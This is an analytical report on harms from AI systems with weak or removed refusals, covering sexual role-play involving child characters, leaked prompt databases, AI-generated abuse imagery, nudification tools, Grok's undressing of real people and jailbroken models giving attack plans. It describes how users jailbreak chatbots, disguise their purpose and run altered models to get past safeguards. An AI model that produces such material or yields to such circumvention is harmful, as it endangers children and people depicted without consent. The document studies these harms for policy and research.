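Sexual text from language models ranges from lawful erotica to role-play about child abuse, and the harm depends mostly on whom it depicts. The evidence about the most serious material comes from leaks, site catalogues and a few investigations. None shows that someone had removed the refusals from the model involved.

### Adults, real people and child characters

Any direct harm from lawful erotica about invented adults falls on the user, since the characters don't exist. In their Fortune investigation *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed a disabled man with post-traumatic stress disorder who spent three to six hours a day talking to a chatbot modelled on an influencer and said he slept better afterwards. In the same article, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that developers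 can tune such bots to be addictive. The man's long hours could be a sign of either benefit or addiction, and the reporters call the evidence for therapeutic benefits scant.

Sexual fiction about a real person depicts someone who never agreed to it. If the user publishes the story or sends it to the person it depicts, it can humiliate or frighten them. *Character Flaws*, a study of five chatbot platforms by the network-analysis company Graphika, found a sexualised character based on a living actress as a teenager, and found that some true-crime fans build characters of real killers for romantic role-play. These are public figures. A search of public catalogues would miss a user who types a classmate's name into a private chat, and it is unknown how often people do that.

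Researchers and reporters have focused most on sexual role-play with child characters. Developers such as OpenAI treat it more strictly than adult erotica, but removing a model's refusals can remove the limits on both at once. An app's operator can still add a filter for child characters, and Weiss and Sternlicht found that some operators of uncensored apps did.

### How role-play differs from a written story

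A role-play usually starts with a character card, a short text that describes a character's personality, history and opening scene. After each user message, the software sends the model the card and the conversation so far, and the model writes the character's next reply. Unlike a written story, a role-play changes with each message and can continue for as long as the user wants.

In role-play, the user also takes part in the events instead of reading about them. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, treats simulated abuse as a distinct practice because the chatbot helps to create it. The report argues that simulated abuse can desensitise users and serve as a rehearsal for real abuse. It also points out that developers often train models on users' approval, which makes a model more likely to continue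 whatever story the user begins.

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) tested 16 popular platforms with 5,000 questions across 16 safety categories and found a "critical safety deficit". They link the risk partly to how immersive and personalised the conversations are.

A model asked for a story can refuse once, but in role-play it can refuse at any message. If a model refused one message in 20, and each decision were independent, it would get through a 50-message role-play without refusing only about 8% of the time. Real decisions are not independent, since a model that has already complied may be more likely to continue. Even so, a model that never refuses offers users uninterrupted role-play, which an occasional successful jailbreak does not.

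### Prompts on exposed servers

Most private role-play leaves no public record, but badly secured servers sometimes reveal it. UpGuard (2025), a security company, studied servers that used a free program to run open-weight models. In March 2025 it found about 400 of them open to the internet at any one time, and 117 of these exposed the text users sent to the model.

Most of the 117 were barely in use. Fifty showed a standard test question, and 44 showed no prompt. Three had long, elaborate erotic role-plays, and two of those often received new messages. UpGuard recorded the prompts on these two once a minute for 24 hours without sending any messages of its own. After removing duplicates, it had 952 messages, or about 40 an hour.

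The researchers counted 108 scenarios, using the first 100 characters of each message to tell them apart. Five involved children, and the researchers report sexual content about fictional children aged 7 to 12. The other scenarios included adult characters, such as a 21-year-old student described in a press report in the AI Incident Database.

The sample shows that people use open-weight models for sexual role-play about children, outside the large commercial services. It is far too small to show how common this is. Five of the 108 scenarios (about 4.6%) involved children, and even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The uncertainty is greater because the scenarios came from two servers on one day, and a single user could have written all five. The share of messages, as opposed to scenarios, that involved children is also unknown.

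UpGuard names the models on the three servers but does not say whether anyone had removed their refusals. The models may never have had any, or the instructions at the start of each role-play may have acted as a jailbreak.

### The Muah.AI breach

A much larger leak came from Muah.AI, a hosted service that offers artificial girlfriends, boyfriends and other companions. eSafety's *Muah.AI* describes the service as having uncensored text chats, generated photos and voice conversations. In September 2024 a hacker stole its database. The database contained 1.9 million email addresses as well as users' prompts, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked.

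The hacker took the data to 404 Media, which reported the breach in October. Many prompts asked for role-play about child sexual abuse. The database linked prompts to email addresses, many of which looked like personal accounts under users' real names. Troy Hunt, the founder of Have I Been Pwned, wrote in *Weekly update 421* of "an enormous volume" of requests for child sexual abuse material. None of these reports gives a count of such requests, and the 1.9 million addresses include people who asked only for adult content.

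It is also unclear how much of the leaked material concerned text rather than images. Have I Been Pwned describes the prompts as instructions for generating images, while 404 Media describes instructions for creating chatbots that would act out the scenes. The service offered both, so the leak may contain both. Kotaku, a games news site, reports that neither 404 Media nor the hacker could confirm that Muah.AI had produced what users had requested.

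The service had told its users that "we don't actively censor or filter AI". After the breach, its administrator said that moderators deleted all child-related chatbots from its public gallery and social media channels. But Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) reports that 404 Media found a moderator telling two people to continue in private messages after they posted in the service's chat group about a character who was reportedly underage. The administrator also accused competitors of paying for the hack, but the hacker told 404 Media that it began as curiosity about a poorly built site.

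No public account identifies the models behind Muah.AI. The hacker called the site "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together", which could refer to its web software as much as to its models. The company may have used models that already lacked refusals, removed the refusals itself, or written instructions that bypassed them. Its own statement makes clear that it refused to filter, though it could have done so because it hosted the service.

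Reports of extortion followed within days. *The muah.ai data breach*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, cites reports that criminals had contacted IT staff whose details were in the data and demanded access to their employers' systems, which could be worth far more than a direct payment. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald attributes a claim of extortion attempts to a social media account. Malwarebytes noted that the attempts might be based on actual activity on the site or only on leaked addresses. The threat is credible because the data was so sensitive, but it isn't clear from these reports how many people the criminals contacted or whether anyone gave in.

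Extortionists can also target people whose fantasies were lawful, because embarrassment may be enough leverage. A similar leak in April 2026 exposed more than 100,000 users of another service, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* warned those users to expect sexual extortion. This harm comes from storing intimate text alongside users' identities, whether or not the model has refusals. Running a model at home avoids that central database, but the text is safer only if the computer is more secure than the servers UpGuard found.

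### Chub AI and the catalogues of characters

Some platforms publish their characters, which makes them easier to count than private chats. The best-documented example is Chub AI, which opened in March 2023. Its founder told Weiss and Sternlicht that he created it because Character.AI, a larger service, did not allow certain content. When their investigation appeared in January 2024, the site offered more than 500 text-based sexual scenarios involving children.

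At first, Chub AI only let users share and try out characters. In July 2023 it added its own paid chat service, built on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and its founder said annualised revenue had passed $1 million. He compared the site to an archive of fan fiction and told reporters that he did not moderate the text behind the role-plays but "heavily" moderated the pictures advertising them. The reporters still found many sexually explicit cartoons, some of child characters.

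It is unknown whether the chat service, Chub AI, used a model with its refusals removed. Meta released one version of Llama 2 with refusal training and another without, and Weiss and Sternlicht do not say which one Chub AI used or whether it altered the model.

A year later, Graphika searched Chub AI and four other platforms for characters active on 31 January 2025. It found more than 10,000 sexualised characters that presented as minors or appeared in role-play about minors. Nearly all were on Chub AI, where 7,140 were labelled as sexualised underage girls and about 4,000 as underage characters in sexual scenarios. The other four platforms had just over 100 between them. The total therefore describes one site's catalogue and is weak evidence about the whole industry. Comparing it with the 500 scenarios from 2024 would not measure growth either, because the reporters and Graphika counted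 differently.

A character's existence doesn't show that anyone has chatted with it, and Graphika's analysts did not chat with any of these characters. But some were clearly popular. The Chub AI cards that Graphika reproduces each show between about 20,000 and 109,000 chats. Graphika chose these cards as examples, so they may be more popular than most, and one person can start many chats.

A card is also separate from the model that plays the character. Some of the cards recommended OpenAI's GPT-4, which had refusals, while others listed open-weight models. Graphika found skilled users who jailbroke closed models and others who ran retrained open-weight models on their own computers. Users could therefore have run the same character by any of these methods. Among the people making sexual characters, some on Reddit thought child characters went too far, while contributors to a technology board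 on 4chan showed little concern.

In 2026, McGlynn and colleagues found few limits on abusive role-play, including on services with millions of users. Some companies prohibited sexual abuse content, but users could still create such scenes, and some companies did not look for violations. However, hosted services can change their practices. eSafety reports that companies made changes under regulatory scrutiny and that one companion service, Nomi, for example, improved its detection of child sexual abuse material.

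### Abuse images on a chatbot site and advice to offenders

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them taken down. Its *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) describes a site that looked like an ordinary companion service but had a hidden section where chatbots simulated the sexual abuse of children, alongside AI-generated images of abuse. The site's creators and users had made the chatbots' characters.

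Analysts acted on 17 reports of illegal images from the site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. Most of the images showed sexual posing or nudity, and most depicted children who appeared to be 11 to 13. The figure does not count conversations or users, because the IWF's remit covers visual material. The site offered to generate more images, but the analysts did not try this, and IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) says they could not confirm whether the chatbots had made the existing ones. Neither publication identifies the language model or says whether it had refusals.

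The 2026 report adds that analysts have since found chatbot pages displaying images of confirmed abuse victims. Displaying these images directly harms real people, even if the accompanying conversation is fictional.

Evidence that offenders get advice on grooming from chatbots is weaker. McGlynn and colleagues list advice on grooming children among the ways chatbots can enable abuse. The IWF says text chatbots could tell offenders how to commit abuse, but it documents a different use. Its analysts found people on dark web forums discussing how they hid their purpose to get technical help with image generators from ordinary commercial chatbots. Those chatbots still had their refusals, which failed because the questions looked harmless.

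Models without refusals would probably give such advice more readily, since uncensored models answered many more child abuse prompts than ordinary ones in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. Offenders also had written guidance from other sources, such as a manual of more than 210 pages on extorting images from children, which the IWF obtained in 2024. The IWF does not suggest that a chatbot wrote it. A model could add harm by giving an offender advice tailored to a particular child, but neither the IWF's chatbot findings nor the comparison documents a case of this.

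### What these cases reveal about refusals

Jailbroken commercial models have been used for the same kind of role-play. Krebs on Security (2024) reported on illicit chatbots that ran on stolen access to companies' cloud accounts, used jailbreaks to get past content filters and often veered into child sexual exploitation.

| Case | Model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Servers found by UpGuard | Named open-weight models | Unknown |
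| Muah.AI | Not identified | Unknown; the service said it did not filter |
| Chub AI's chat service in 2023 | Llama 2 | Unknown |
| Characters counted by Graphika | Many, both closed and open-weight | Jailbroken in some closed models; unknown in open-weight ones |
| Chatbot site found by IWF | Not identified | Unknown |
| Technical help reported by IWF | Commercial chatbots | In place; users hid their purpose |
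| Chatbots on stolen accounts, reported by Krebs on Security | Hosted commercial models | Jailbroken |

Some of the unknown entries may well come from models whose refusals were removed, since the descriptions of many uncensored models mention sexual role-play. The cases in the table cannot show what share of the role-play depended on removing refusals.

One reason to expect some added harm from open-weight models is that they could restore access for users whom OpenAI had banned. Before Llama, many uncensored chatbots ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could close an account or block a jailbreak. One developer described the chatbots' makers as playing "Whac-a-Mole" with the company. Chub AI later advertised uncensored alternatives directly to people whom OpenAI had banned.

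Fear of detection may have a similar effect. The IWF's analysts saw offenders warn each other against using cloud services to make abuse images because companies could trace them. People who want illegal or shameful text also have this reason to prefer a private model. If hosted services became stricter, more of them might move to private models, where neither companies nor researchers could see what they wrote.

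### Whether fictional material replaces abuse or leads to it

Some people argue that fictional sexual material about children gives those attracted to children an outlet that harms nobody. Others argue that it makes abuse seem normal and leads some users to offend. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, review both arguments and firmly reject the first. Their definition covers only images and video, so their conclusions apply to stories and role-play only by analogy.

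The case for substitution rests on a moral claim and a factual claim. Ó Ciardha and colleagues attribute both to the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri, who wrote in 2018, before modern image generators. The moral claim is that making and using the material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved. The factual claim is that access to it could prevent some people from abusing a child. Jacob Appel, who directs ethics education in psychiatry at Mount Sinai in New York, told Weiss and Sternlicht that sexual chatbots might have "an important protective value for real children", but that it was too early for firm conclusions. Chub AI's founder, who had a financial interest in the argument, made it more confidently.

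The main empirical support comes from comparisons of whole populations. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2011 study of the Czech Republic by Milton Diamond and colleagues as an example of research linking wider access to pornography, including child abuse material, with lower rates of sexual offending. They caution that such studies are natural experiments, in which researchers observe a change they did not control. Policing, the reporting of crimes and much else may change over the same years. Researchers also cannot tell from national figures whether the people who used the material were the ones who would otherwise have offended.

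Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways material could instead lead to offending. A user may grow used to one kind of content and look for something more extreme. Material that seems safe and legal may also draw in someone whose moral beliefs or fear of punishment had held them back. Online communities can strengthen both effects by telling users that nobody is being harmed. In 2021, Larissa Christensen and colleagues similarly argued that the fantasies of people who use virtual abuse material may escalate and that anonymity may weaken their inhibitions.

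These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is incomplete. Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence directly links beliefs that minimise harm to a risk of offending. They also say that not everyone who seeks more extreme pornography moves on to illegal material.

The most relevant data come from surveys of people who view real abuse material. A 2022 study by Tegan Insoll and colleagues surveyed them anonymously on the dark web. Those who viewed material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. According to the IWF, 58% of the 1,546 respondents at least occasionally feared that their viewing could lead to sexual acts against a child. In an earlier survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, 37% said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing abuse material.

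These figures are alarming and, unlike national crime rates, describe individual users, but they don't show that viewing caused the contact. A person with a stronger sexual interest in children may both view more material and be more likely to approach a child. The respondents also chose to take part, and the survey had no comparison group of similar people who had never viewed such material. Above all, the respondents had watched recordings of real abuse, and people who use only invented text may differ from them in important ways.

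Child protection bodies often state the conclusion more strongly than this evidence allows. In the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), an official of Britain's National Crime Agency says that AI abuse material "fuels and escalates offending". Hardy's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (2025), written for the IWF, says research shows that such material can normalise abuse and escalate offending. The IWF also says there is no evidence that AI material works as harm reduction. That is a fair objection to promoting it as a treatment, but it does not prove that the material causes abuse.

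Several harms that Ó Ciardha and colleagues identify do not depend on how this dispute is resolved. AI images can depict real children, build on recordings of their abuse, help criminals extort them and take up investigators' time. Wholly invented text does few of these things, so the case against it relies more on normalisation and escalation, which are the hardest effects to measure.

Role-play could strengthen either effect. A character that responds to the user might replace other material more completely than a fixed story, as the substitution argument requires. It might also be a more effective rehearsal, as McGlynn and colleagues fear, especially if the role-play portrays the child as willing. Little research has examined these questions. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls, half of which concerned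 a single chatbot, Replika.

Both sides could also be right about different people. Suppose role-play led 10 users in every 1,000 to abuse a child and kept another 10 from doing so. The number of offenders would stay the same, so a national study would find no effect, but some children would suffer abuse they would otherwise have escaped. To separate the two groups, researchers would need to follow people over time, with a comparison group and a reliable measure of offending. They could not ethically assign people at random to use abuse material, and few users would identify themselves.

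Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that the risks appear to outweigh any speculative benefit, and that anyone who calls the material harmless needs extraordinary evidence. The direct harm to real children supports that demand for images, but for invented text it rests more on a judgment that wrongly permitting harmful material would be worse than wrongly withholding a useful outlet. They do not rule out that carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, could help some people avoid offending, if research under strict legal and ethical limits supported it. Unsupervised role-play on a private computer has none of those controls.

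## Sexual images and video

Most image generators cannot refuse a request the way a chatbot can, so people who make abuse images with them usually have no refusals to remove. Developers rely on other safeguards, which fail in different ways. Hotlines have counted AI images far more carefully than AI text, and their totals do not measure what uncensored chatbots produce.

### How image models limit what they produce

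A typical image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the user's written description. Its developers train it on a very large number of captioned pictures, and it learns which shapes and textures go with particular words. It does not converse with the user, and nobody has trained it to refuse requests.

The first safeguard is to leave sexual images out of the training data, which makes the model bad at producing them. Leaving out only the illegal ones isn't enough. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

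Many developers have not filtered their training data carefully. In 2023 researchers found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a widely used set of five billion captioned images. Its maintainers later updated it, but early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, had already been trained on data that included some illegal material. The analyst Leonie Oehmig explains in ISD's *Popular image generation models are creating deepfake nudes* that many image models can produce explicit pictures unless companies add safeguards, because their training data included sexual images.

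Other safeguards apply when someone uses the model. A service can block certain words in prompts and use a separate program to check each finished picture and withhold any that fail. A person who downloads the model can run it without either safeguard. Filtering the training data gives more lasting protection because the model then lacks the ability to make such images, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which filtering made models harder to alter. However, further training can still restore the ability, and older models trained on unfiltered data remain available.

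People adapt open image models to produce abuse imagery by training them further. This training can give an image model a new ability, such as reproducing a specific person's face, whereas removing a language model's refusals adds no ability.

Some public tools lack even simple checks. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined popular demonstrations on Hugging Face that let visitors run image and video models in a browser. Only 3% of the demonstrations checked the finished images, and none checked the user's text or photos. These counts may contain errors because a language model read the code for each demonstration. They also gave nine image-editing models an AI-generated photo of a person and one plain request to undress them. Seven complied without a jailbreak or any change to the model.

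### Where a language model's refusals matter

When someone asks a chatbot for a picture, a language model usually handles the request first. It may write a detailed description for a separate image model or produce the picture itself. Either way, it can decline, and then no picture appears.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 90 of every 100 abusive requests, and a filter on finished pictures catches nine of the other ten, so one picture gets through. If somebody removed the chatbot's refusals and the filter still caught nine in every ten pictures, ten would get through.

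People who can remove a language model's refusals can also type a description straight into an image model. Removing the refusals therefore gives them little they lacked, apart from help writing descriptions.

An uncensored language model may make more difference to someone who runs an app, who can join it to an image model and offer both to people with no technical skill. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a page of statistics for 2025, describes companion sites that could generate criminal images alongside role-play with child characters. Members of the public found these sites through adverts on mainstream social media. The page does not identify the sites' language models or say whether anyone had removed their refusals.

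### The IWF's image and video counts

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The charity placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Category A is the most serious of three legal categories in Britain and includes rape and sexual torture.

AI material is still a small share of what the IWF handles, and the charity cautions that its count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The 8,029 items came from 491 reports, or about 16 items per report, so a few large finds could change the annual total considerably.

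Other problems make the count too low. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or the file's metadata indicates this, and the best AI images now look like photographs. Some of the "other" videos may therefore be unrecognised AI videos. Analysts also cannot see what people keep on private computers or send through encrypted services.

The jump in videos makes the overall growth look faster than it was. The Internet Watch Foundation reports 15,036 AI images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined, which implies about 7,000 in 2024 if both years use the same definition. The total would then have risen by only about 15% in 2025, while still images fell by about a third. Analysts noticed a similar shift and suggest that people who had been making still images moved to video, although the charity does not record this. Several developers released open video models in 2025, and offenders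 started using them immediately. That would explain much of the increase without any change in how often language models refuse.

Still images have since increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. (Subtracting videos from the 2025 total gives a slightly different count, 4,586.) This comparison exaggerates the longer trend because 2025 was a low year for still images. At the pace of early 2026, the full-year total would be about 12,600, roughly 80% more than in 2024. The new figures exclude video, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's coverage.

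The IWF concludes from the gap between 65% and 43% that people are using AI to create more violent material. This is plausible, since someone with a video model can depict an act without access to a child. But the IWF counted videos rather than the people who make them, so one prolific maker with extreme tastes could raise the percentage. The IWF itself describes forum members who produce a great deal and have large followings. The gap is good evidence about the material analysts find, but weaker evidence that AI changes what a typical offender wants.

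### Models trained on known victims

Someone who trains an image model on an abuser's recordings of a child can produce new pictures of that child indefinitely, including pictures of acts that never happened. The IWF says such models turn a single instance of abuse into a "renewable, tradeable commodity".

In December 2025 the charity's analysts found 202 adapted models on one dark web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others those of child actors, influencers and young sports stars. The rest produced particular body features or sexual acts without depicting any specific child, so the number of models is not a count of victims. The charity's 2024 research found that one offender, who analysts believe is still active, had shared links to models of 128 different victims.

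One of the children whose abuse was used to train these models is a girl whom the IWF calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and recordings of the abuse spread widely online. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on those recordings and offered the models for free. Analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never took place.

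In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen images of their abuse, and 30% said this had happened. The survey long predates AI image generators, so it doesn't measure their effect, but it shows why new images can harm survivors years after the physical abuse ended. A survivor known as Megan told the Guardian in 2024 that altered versions of images might give the false impression that she had enjoyed the abuse.

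As with uncensored language models, copies of these models remain after the originals are deleted, and their small files make them especially easy to copy. Counting them may also become less useful, because some newer image models can imitate a particular child without extra training.

AI also lets offenders victimise children who had not been abused before. Hugh Nelson, who was convicted in Britain in 2024, used 3D software with an AI function to turn everyday photographs of real children into abuse images. He sold some and gave others away. The IWF's account of the case does not mention a language model.

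Offenders also use AI to sharpen old recordings, which makes people more likely to share them again. On one forum, analysts saw users discuss altering faces and surroundings in real recordings to prevent identification. If that succeeds, police may fail to trace a child who needs rescue, or mistake the child for a synthetic one.

### What the US hotline's figures count

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US hotline to which online companies and the public report suspected child exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the hotline received more than 400,000 reports with some link to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024.

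| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A link to AI, with too little information to tell how anyone used it | More than 200,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and text | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
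| Users who generated or possessed AI abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the reports clearly concern AI abuse material that a user made or kept. The true share is probably higher, because about half lack the information needed to classify them. A report may also concern a failed attempt to generate material, in which case it is a sign that the company's safeguards and monitoring worked.

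People who generate images on their own computers don't appear in these figures unless someone else finds out and reports them. The CyberTipline therefore provides better evidence about hosted services than about the private use of altered models. A company that monitors carefully may also send more reports than a careless company whose service is abused more.

The total has changed considerably since March, when NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), an early summary, put it at more than 1.5 million reports. Amazon had submitted 1.1 million of them after scanning pictures from the public web before using them to train its models. Amazon later had people review the matches, found that 99.6% were false positives, and retracted those reports. It confirmed 4,376 matches as abuse material. Amazon says it knows of no case of its models generating such material.

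By then, many people had misread the numbers. The hotline's form had a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies ticked for anything from a synthetic image to a real one in a training set. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, points out that Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, none of which involved AI-generated abuse material. That was at least 78% of the reports, yet a New York Times headline had presented the figures as a flood of AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC told her that it was working on more detailed reporting, but that companies would still decide what information to give.

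A separate count may be a better measure of the images themselves. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files had flagged only about 11,000.

### Nudification of adults and classmates

Nudification tools need only an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, so anyone with a picture online can become a target. Many can now also turn that photograph into a sexual video.

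Nudification websites are also cheap. A study published by the computing association USENIX looked at 20 of them as of August 2024 and found an average price of $0.64 per picture. Sellers on a deepfake forum had charged an average of $87.50 per commissioned video. Part of that gap may reflect the difference between a picture and a video. The websites also require no technical skill.

Other people download adapted image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. As with language models, download counts do not show how much the models are used.

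In June 2026 Transformer found a Hugging Face user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around US politics. The targets included a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. All the tools worked with an image model that people mainly use for pornography, and none had an age check. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent. The tools' names make their purpose clear, but the investigation does not establish how many images people made with them.

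Bouchaud and Semenzin collected some of the only direct evidence of what users request. They put their own image-editing demonstrations on Hugging Face for a week and recorded the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the photo, and 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor.

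Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of the requests, so the political figures in Transformer's investigation are unusual targets. The researchers could not tell how many of the other photos showed real people.

The researchers regard 73% as a minimum, because they had not advertised the demonstrations as sexual. But the figure could also be too high, because a user who received an error may have reworded the request and tried again, which would count as another distinct request. The researchers deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so they cannot say how many people were responsible.

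Pupils also use these tools on classmates. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls came forward as victims and investigators identified 11 boys as having made or circulated the images. In a survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre, 12% of people aged 13 to 17 had seen others their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of someone. This figure doesn't show how many teenagers have made them, since a whole class may know about one incident.

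Reports from children are rising too. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA. Better awareness of the service could account for some of the increase, and the children may not always know how an image was made.

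Offenders can also use fake nudes for blackmail. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender made a fake one, then used it to demand real ones. Refusing to send an image therefore no longer protects a child from this kind of blackmail.

Adults who already publish sexual images of themselves can also be victims. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a sex worker who found a picture online of herself kissing a famous person she had never kissed. She was used to posting revealing photos, but experienced the altered one as a betrayal. Her case shows that the harm comes from the lack of consent and not from nudity alone.

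### Grok

In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes large numbers of fake sexual images of women and children. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a study, reported by the Guardian, which estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

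Nobody had removed Grok's refusals. It was a hosted service, so its operator could have blocked the requests, checked the finished pictures or suspended the users. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these safeguards was missing or failed. The tool was also part of a social network, so users did not need to find a specialist website and could share the results at once.

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it said X had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said the tool would stop undressing real people in images, but only in places where this is illegal.

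Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* sets out possible fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. Britain's data protection regulator also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

Dark web offenders showed less interest in Grok. In January 2026 the IWF saw one offender share 16 images that he claimed to have made with it. The IWF could not verify his claim. Three of the images met the legal threshold for Category C, the least severe. Other users avoided Grok for fear of being traced, and some forums banned anyone who tried to make abuse images with cloud services. These offenders preferred to run open image models on their own computers, where X's new restrictions had no effect.

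## Violent content: instructions, encouragement, propaganda and threats

Violent text can help someone carry out an attack, but it can also do harm without containing instructions. The table groups violent text by how it could hurt people.

| Kind of output | How it could do harm | Evidence from models without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical help | Makes an attack easier or deadlier | One unconfirmed claim; staged demonstrations |
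| Encouragement | Strengthens a person's resolve to attack | Staged demonstrations |
| Propaganda and hate | Recruits supporters or spreads hostility | One test of a very small chatbot |
| Threats against a named person | Frighten or silence the target | No identified case |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Leads users to hurt themselves | Makers' descriptions of their models |
| Violent fiction | Harms nobody directly if the characters are invented | Makers' descriptions of their models |

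This evidence is thin. The best-documented attacks all involved mainstream chatbots, whose refusals nobody had removed.

### A claim in a chat room

The "uncensored" AI in NPR's story about a pro-ISIS chat room was apparently a website called Uncensored AI. In its January 2026 bulletin *Extremist Content Online*, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that tracks extremists, reported that a user had posted what looked like an exchange with the site about the quantity of explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The user also claimed that the paid version would explain how to make any explosive. The project's researchers tried the free version and could not get step-by-step instructions.

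The claim is therefore about a hosted service, and the bulletin does not identify the model behind it or say whether anyone had removed its refusals. The researchers did not try the paid version, so their failed test doesn't disprove the claim about it. But the only evidence for that claim is an anonymous user's statement in a chat room, and the bulletin doesn't connect the exchange to an actual attack.

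### Demonstrations for US lawmakers

On 22 April 2026, NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, let members of Congress question models whose refusals had been removed. The US Department of Homeland Security funds the centre. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), which reprints a Politico story, describes research by the centre in which users asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

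The organisers concealed the models' names, so nobody else can repeat the comparison or check whether the two models differed in anything besides refusals. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether anyone assessed the plans. One congressman reported that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but a fluent answer can be wrong, and few legislators could tell whether it was. The demonstrations confirm that altered models will answer, as the compliance rates had already shown, but they are not evidence that the answers would work.

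No company sees conversations with these models, but police who seize a computer may find the model on it, along with any saved chats. NCITE also describes the conversations as untraceable by anyone, including the police, which is too strong.

### Whether a search engine would do as well

A common objection is that libraries and search engines already supply such information. Weidmann's comparison of a model to a search engine implies this, and OpenAI has made a similar argument in court. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make the case in more detail in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. They point out that terrorists have researched targets from their laptops for years, and that language models mainly help them make better use of what is already online. They expect gains in efficiency rather than new abilities, and note that a model's invented facts can mislead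 an attacker too. They add that recent attackers have often chosen knives and vehicles, which require little research.

*Guardrails Under Test* compares models' answers with web search results. For each request, the testers automatically ran equivalent searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of nearly 2,500 responses gave usable help beyond what the searches found. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond easily available public information.

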